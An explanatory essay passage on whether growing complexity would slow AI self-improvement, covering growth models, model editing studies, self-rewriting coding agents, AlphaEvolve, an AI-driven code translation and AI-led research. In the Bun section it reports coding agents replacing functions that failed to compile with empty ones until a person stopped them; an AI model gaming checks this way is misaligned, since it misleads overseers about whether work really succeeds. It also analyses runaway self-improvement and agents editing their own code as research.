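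The history of computer chips provides some evidence about how quickly the work grows. In 1998, Hanson asked for figures on the number of researchers behind Moore's law, and Nicholas Bloom and three other economists published them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in their most recent data as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over those roughly four decades, so each doubling took roughly 15 percent more researchers than the last.

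The 18-fold rise works out to 15 percent per doubling, far below the 100 percent that would prevent runaway growth if a were 1, so it supports the slowing argument less than it seems to. In a scenario that Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed in 1998, and that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, AI researchers keep speeding up their own computers and reach infinite speed after four years. If each doubling takes 15 percent more work than the last, they reach it after about four years and eight months.

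Naam used Intel as evidence against a takeoff, since the company uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processors to design better processors, yet the doubling time has stayed roughly constant. But as Yudkowsky had argued in 1998, better chips did not improve the engineers' brains, so a was small. Even with AI researchers, each new generation of chips would still require more capital and new manufacturing methods, which more thinking does not immediately supply.

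Other fields have become harder much faster than chip design. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research effort as the last. If AI design became harder at that rate and a were 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

None of these figures isolates the effect of complexity, because the number of researchers needed also rises as easy ideas run out. The growth equation combines both effects in b. If b were high enough to prevent runaway growth, that would support the slowing argument's conclusion but would not show that complexity was the reason.

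### Estimates for AI software

Recent work on self-improving AI mostly uses a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the version for AI. A is the efficiency of the AI's software, meaning how much work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and C is the computing power devoted to research. The amount of AI labour is C × A, and efficiency grows at the rate

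dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power stays fixed, this equation becomes the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so progress runs away when λ is greater than β.

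The LessWrong post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* calls the two possible outcomes a "software singularity", in which efficiency doubles faster and faster on fixed hardware, and a "software fizzle", in which each doubling takes longer than the last. Researchers usually locate the boundary between them by estimating the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. In Jones's model, the returns are λ/β and the boundary is at 1.

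Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the returns for computer chess were about 0.83. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organization Forethought, put the returns for AI software as a whole between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. If λ is 1 and AI does all the research, which it does not yet do, these figures have very different consequences:

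| Estimate | Returns to research | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| AI software, low | 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 15% longer |
| AI software, central | 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| AI software, high | 3.6 | 39% shorter |

The central estimate falls just on the side of runaway growth, but the range includes both growth that quickly fizzles out and growth that quickly explodes. The evidence comes from a period when human researchers did nearly all the work and the computing power for their experiments was also growing fast. Crediting the progress mainly to the researchers gives a higher estimate of the returns to their work than crediting it to the extra experiments.

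Ord's August 2026 analysis gives no new estimate of these exponents. He also cautions that a model of efficiency is not really a model of intelligence, because doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers without making any of them smarter. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would if that brought larger gains.

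### Limits on computing power and experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, which use computing power. If the number of experiments stays fixed, extra thinking helps less and less. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that doubling both doubles it, while doubling only one raises it by 41 percent. With experiments fixed, a falls from 1 to 0.5. At Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, each doubling of efficiency would then take 26 percent more time than the last, instead of 11 percent less. If extra thinking were useless without more experiments, a would be 0 and each doubling would take 78 percent more time than the last.

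But more efficient software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency let researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same computers, a would return to 1. This is plausible for experiments on small systems, but less so if researchers have to test ideas on systems as large as the best current ones, because those systems grow with the available computing power. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI companies to estimate how easily thinking can replace computing power. In one of their models it could do so easily, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of the largest systems, it could hardly do so at all.

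Coupling could make this limit worse, because researchers may have to train and test the whole system each time they change one part. Complexity would then reduce the useful effort an AI can supply and increase the work each improvement requires.

Extra computing power can also sustain growth that would otherwise slow down. If λ is 1 and β is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency on fixed hardware takes 41 percent longer than the last. But if computing power doubles every year, efficiency can keep doubling every six months for as long as that hardware growth continues. In Jones's similar explanation of economic growth, ideas get harder to find, but a growing population supplies more people to look for them.

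### The time each round takes

A growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Someone has to design a new system, train it and test it before it can start work on the next. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and argues that ability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a day, for example, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, so ability at the end of the year is still finite, however large the improvement in each round.

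How quickly the rounds get shorter matters more here than the size of the improvements. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so ability does not become infinite at any finite date.

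Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows how much the length of a round can matter. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team raised the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced to 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes, because about 0.6 percent of them emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled them every tenth of a second. Similarly, a slow stage of testing could make an AI's takeoff hundreds of times slower without changing its returns to research.

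How long a round of AI self-improvement could take depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that redesigning a *scaffold*, the software that gives an AI model its tools and instructions, takes seconds, while improving the main stage of a model's training takes months and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. He expects the fastest of these to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the AI changes, since an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold still runs on the same model.

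If rounds cannot become arbitrarily short, growth may speed up for a while and then settle into a faster exponential. In the earlier case with a p of 1.5, the first doubling takes a year and the eighth takes about a month. If no round can take less than a month or do more than double the AI's ability, growth from then on is one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. Ord's limit therefore rules out infinite ability but still allows a hard takeoff. He points out that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

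### When complexity stops improvement altogether

In the growth equation, ability never stops rising, even when growth is slow. If p is −1, for example, ability grows as the square root of time, so each doubling takes four times as long as the last. Ord notes that the endless growth is a byproduct of the equation's simple form. Real systems have limits, some of them set by the laws of physics, the quality of the training data or the kind of hardware. He suggests that an AI could also struggle with its own growing size or complexity and stop improving well before it reached the best possible design.

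Ord represents such limits by subtracting a second term that starts small and eventually cancels the growth. In one version, if f(A) is the rate of growth without the limit, the actual rate is

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Suppose A starts at 1, f(A) is A^1.5 and K is 1,000. One could think of the subtracted term as effort that the AI must spend on keeping an increasingly complicated system working:

| Ability, compared with the start | Share of growth lost |
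|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 50 | 35% |
| 100 | 100% |

A company that measured the AI's progress until its ability had risen tenfold would calculate a p of about 1.49, well inside the range for runaway growth, even though the AI could never become more than a hundred times as able as it was at the start. The company could also make the opposite mistake, because an AI that slows down for a while may speed up again after overcoming a difficulty. Ord therefore argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A p above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, but he recommends also tracking how p changes and how far generation times can fall.

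## What do today's AI systems show?

In 1998 Yudkowsky imagined that people would write a seed AI by hand and that it would then rewrite itself, while Leitl expected people to grow an AI by artificial evolution. Today's leading AI systems have features of both. Each has a *neural network*, which learns from examples, surrounded by ordinary code that gives the network tools and instructions. An AI can help to improve such a system by changing what the network has learned, rewriting the surrounding code, or doing the research that leads to a better network. Complexity hinders some of this work much more than the rest.

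### Why large networks are easy to train

A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called *weights*, start out random. A training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. It then moves each weight slightly in that direction and goes on to the next example. Programmers call this *gradient descent* because it reduces the error step by step, like walking downhill.

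A programmer can write a small language model and its training program in a few hundred lines, while a large model has billions of weights that nobody chooses one by one. As with the genome and the adult brain, short instructions produce something very complicated. But a full description of how to rebuild the model would also have to include the enormous amount of text it learned from.

Kauffman's model might lead us to expect training to get stuck early. The weights interact strongly, and in his model strong interactions fill the landscape with low peaks. Training goes downhill instead of up, so it would get trapped in a *local minimum*, a hollow from which every small step leads up, though there is deeper ground elsewhere.

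*Connections between physics, mathematics and deep learning* (2018) uses a simple count to explain why networks rarely get stuck during training. At a point where the error surface is level, the error may curve up or down in each direction, and the network is stuck only if it curves up in all of them. If both are equally likely and there are D directions, one for each weight, the chance of being stuck is 1 in 2^D. That is one in 1,024 with ten weights and about one in 10^30 with a hundred. Nearly all the other level points are *saddle points*, where at least one direction leads down.

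The directions are not really independent coin tosses, but an older analysis that allows for this reaches a similar result. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) draws on the mathematics of random functions, in which local minima with a high error become exponentially rarer as the number of dimensions grows. Almost all local minima lie close to the lowest possible error, so a network that gets stuck in one is probably already about as good as it can be. However, the error surface near a saddle point can be so flat that training slows and appears to have stopped.

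Real networks are not random functions, so mathematicians have had to study them separately. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studies small two-layer networks in a test where a student network learns to reproduce the answers of a teacher network. A student the same size as its teacher can get stuck at several distinct levels of error. Giving the student slightly more neurons than it needs turns poor minima into saddle points, but some traps can remain.

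This is Conrad's idea that an added dimension can open a way off a peak, and it is better evidence for the enabling argument than most of what biologists have found. It works because gradient descent also satisfies the argument's third premise, that finding helpful changes must not become much harder as complexity grows. In Orr's model, random mutations are less likely to help an organism with more traits. Gradient descent instead calculates the helpful direction for every weight at once, using about twice the computation needed to run the network, whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion. The computation per example still grows with the network, but only in proportion to the number of weights.

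Having many weights makes a network easy to train well, but each further improvement still takes much more computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, over the range they tested, each 10 percent cut in a language model's error took about eight times as much computing power as the last. Their result is about diminishing returns to computing power, which would limit progress even if complexity caused no trouble.

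### Changing one fact at a time

Coupling does much more harm when someone wants to change one thing in a trained network and leave the rest alone. Many facts depend on the same weights, so correcting one fact can disturb others. *Model editing* methods try to avoid this, for example by locating the weights that matter most for a fact and changing only those.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods on language models with seven or eight billion weights. A typical edit taught the model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96 percent. When Yang and colleagues asked about the edited facts in an ordinary way and let the model answer freely, the average on one of the models was 38.5 percent. Earlier researchers had supplied the correct answer word by word as the model went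 along, so one wrong word could not lead to another. They had also ignored any words beyond the length of the correct answer, which hid cases where a model gave the right name and then kept repeating it.

A self-improving AI would have to make many changes, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. These are their results for the model Llama 2:

| Method | Success of a single edit | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
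|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61% | 53% | 7% |
| ROME | 59% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| GRACE | 1% | 2% | 100% |

ROME and MEMIT, which locate the important weights and change them, worked fairly well the first time, but repeated use ruined the model. In a smaller test of MEMIT with five batches of 20 facts, each new batch damaged the earlier ones, and the model learned later batches less well. GRACE keeps its edits outside the original weights, much as a modular program keeps a new function apart from the old ones. The model therefore lost nothing, but it rarely gave the new answers, because the edits seldom worked when the question came with extra instructions.

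Better methods have since removed much of the difficulty, so these results support the slowing argument less strongly than they appear to. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that previous researchers had trained the model on each fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next. Yang and Tang's team instead went through all the facts repeatedly in small groups, and chose better weights to change. The model then absorbed 100,000 edits, ten times as many as anyone had managed before, without losing its general abilities. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes a method that stayed effective through 500,000 edits on one set of facts and two million on another. On one model, several older methods had almost no success after at most 20,000 edits.

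Much of the trouble therefore came from the methods rather than the networks, as Leitl suspected of processors in 1998. The successful fine-tuning method also resembles ordinary training, because it keeps returning to earlier facts while learning new ones. Coupling between weights does less harm when a program adjusts them together. But teaching a model two million facts does not make it more intelligent, and companies still depend on further training for that.

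### Agents that rewrite their own code

The code around a network is easier to read and change than its weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves this code by itself. The name comes partly from an earlier proposal for an AI that would rewrite itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so the new system tests its changes instead.

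It starts with one *coding agent*, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring.
2. Have the parent study the records of its own test results, propose a new feature, and write it into a copy of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
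4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the real programming problems in SWE-bench, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned, for example, to view and edit part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The archive helped because some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, as did an ancestor of the first EQU organism in Avida.

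Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with each of its two main features removed in turn. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so the agents it produced got better but it did not. Progress was good at first and then quickly faded. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so a bad change made every later improvement harder.

The version with a fixed improver is a small test of the slowing argument's third premise, that the AI's capacity for the work does not grow fast enough. The job got harder in that version, whether because the agents' code grew more complicated or because the easy improvements ran out. When the improver also got better, progress continued for at least 80 rounds. But EURISKO also worked on its own methods before it stalled. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains,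 and they don't report whether later improvements took more work than earlier ones.

Ord expects improvements to the code around a model to run out soon if the model stays the same. The results partly fit this, because how much the new code helped depended heavily on the model. With o3-mini, the original agent solved 23 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 33 percent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer version of the model used in the run, the scores were 19 and 59.5 percent. A better model can therefore increase the benefit of better code. But the Darwin Gödel Machine could not train a better model, so it could improve only the code.

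Time was another limit. A run took about two weeks and produced one new agent every four hours, because each agent had to make its change and then attempt a long series of tasks. Cheaper and faster tests would speed this up even if the code got no simpler.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two later systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by scoring whole *clades*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It can therefore keep a low-scoring agent whose descendants do well, which means it selects for something close to evolvability.

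### Programs that evolve other programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop to improve programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model "mutates" some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. This is the genetic algorithm Leitl wanted, except that a model trained on a lot of human code makes the changes. Conrad pointed out that most random changes to a program break it, but a language model can often produce a changed program that at least runs.

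*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that AlphaEvolve may keep programs of varying length and complexity, so that one promising design doesn't crowd out the rest. This approach doesn't require deciding in advance whether simple or complicated programs will lead to the best result.

The two systems leave different things in human hands:

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
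|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and working methods | The language model, the tests, the archive and the rule for choosing parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a task that a person has set | The language model, the evaluator and the selection procedure |

Writing the evaluator can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it towards valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the first results. The limit here is how quickly people can specify a goal, and it would remain even if every program AlphaEvolve worked on were short and simple.

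AlphaEvolve has also helped to train the Gemini models that write its changes. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which shortened the total training time by 1 percent. A large improvement to one part of a complicated process may therefore do little for the whole. This is a real case of an AI helping to improve its successors, but Hanson's imaginary engineer makes a 1 percent gain in a month, and a new Gemini model takes much longer than that to arrive.

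### Moving half a million lines of code

The translation of Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript software, provides evidence on how AI handles very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner started the translation in early May 2026 and merged the finished version 11 days later. The work before the merge cost about $165,000 at API prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

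Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at the same time. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. When all the files had been translated, none of the program worked. The copies spent the following days correcting compiler errors and then failures in Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

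The translation resembles reassigning a word of the genetic code, which evolution can hardly do. Sumner writes that, until very recently, a project like Bun could not reverse its choice of programming language. The agents could reverse it because they could change every file at once and leave the program broken for days, as Yudkowsky expected a designer could.

Bun's size did not slow the work much, because the agents could translate most files separately. We would expect this from McNerney and colleagues' model, in which more workers can largely make up for more parts. Coupling caused more trouble. Sumner wanted to divide the new program into about 100 sections, but many parts of the old one depended on each other in circles, which he calls the trickiest kind of error. Agents first had to work out where each piece of the circular code should go. Breaking the circles then revealed about 16,000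 further errors, though 64 agents could divide these among themselves and correct them.

Sumner works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so this is not an independent account. But the Rust version of Bun is in wide use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun. Sumner also acknowledges 19 new bugs, mostly from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one check contained an instruction that Zig always carried out but Rust left out of the finished program.

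A translation is also easier to judge than a new design. The old program showed what the new one had to do, and the tests showed where it failed. The agents did not have to make the code easy to extend or decide whether Bun should work differently.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents extend their own programs as requirements grow, a skill that Sumner's project did not require. It gave agents 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches Python files, and must later extend it to other languages and more complicated patterns. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python may have to rewrite much of it. At each stage, the agent receives its existing program and the new requirements, but has no memory of its earlier work and no access to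 the tests.

No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT 5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed every test at only 14.8 percent of the stages. This measure is strict because the tests also cover earlier requirements, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. But the share of stages at which the agents' programs passed all the basic tests also fell, from 65 percent at the start to 36 percent at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

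The programs also became more tangled. Orlanski and colleagues measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity found in functions with many branches. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs. The average number of highly branched functions grew from about 4 in the first stage to about 24 in the last. Agents tended to add the code for each new requirement to a function that was already complicated, as Lehman's hurried programmers did.

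For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues examined 473 programs that people had developed in public. Erosion had risen in 53 percent of them, little more than one would expect if rises and falls were equally likely. People seem to tidy their code enough to keep erosion roughly steady. Erosion rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but this overstates the difference because each agent step was a whole new set of requirements, while a human programmer's step could be as small as correcting one line.

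These results fit the slowing argument, since each addition cost more and succeeded less often as the programs grew. But the later requirements may have been harder, and an agent without a memory has to read more code as the program gets longer. Orlanski and colleagues also tried instructing the agents to avoid bad habits. This cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed all the tests fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. If tangled code had been the main cause of failure, cleaner code should have helped. It might still help in a program that grows for years, which these problems couldn't test because they had at most eight stages.

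Orlanski and colleagues tested older models than the one Sumner used, but Sumner's agents also had a huge set of tests and a person who corrected the process whenever it went wrong. When they began substituting empty functions for ones that would not compile, he changed their instructions to stop it. With enough tests, an agent doesn't have to foresee every effect of a change, since it can make the change and see what breaks. A seed AI would have plenty of tests for some of its abilities, but far fewer for whether its current design will be easy to improve ten versions later.

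### AI that does AI research

AI research involves choosing what to try and finding out whether it works, as well as writing code, so better coding agents do not automatically produce better AI at the same rate. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revives Allen's complexity brake to argue that AI will help develop itself without causing a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI is automating engineering and will automate basic experiments, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential because more and more of the effort is lost to friction.

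Lambert describes three sources of friction, and only the first is mainly about complexity. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but leading researchers have to make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. This is coupling, as in the model-editing experiments, but he bases the claim on experience rather than measurements. He also recalls that automatic methods for designing networks caused excitement when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but never changed how he worked.

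Extra agents also help less and less, which is another source of friction. A researcher may get a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. The agents are also very similar, so they tend to propose the same solutions. Lambert's remaining concern is money and computing power. Experiments on the largest models are so expensive that people will keep arguing over which experiments to run. Neither problem depends on how complex the AI is. A simple system would also need experiments, and someone would have to choose which to fund.

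Lambert uses *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer design about speeding up only part of a job, to explain the second problem. If a team spends half its time writing code, then even an AI that does that part instantly makes the team only twice as fast, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

The same rule helps to interpret figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. According to ratings made by the company's own models, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervise this work. Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35 percent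 faster. To double the pace, AI would have to save half the total time. The calculation is rough, because a share of the work isn't necessarily a share of the time, and Claude also helps with research that people lead.

In the same month, twelve years after arguing against a hard takeoff, Naam judged that AI had made no clear gains on a set of real research tasks from OpenAI. If he is right, AI still lacks some of the skills that research requires. That could be because research involves many interacting parts, or because good research is hard to score, so there is less to train on.

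Anthropic's figures don't separate these causes either. An AI may fail to speed up research because each change to a model disrupts its other abilities, because experiments have to wait for computers, or because people need time to check the results. A company could learn more by recording why its researchers reject AI-proposed changes, and how long each accepted change waited for a computer or a reviewer. If side effects on other abilities caused a larger share of rejections in larger models, that would be direct evidence for the slowing argument.
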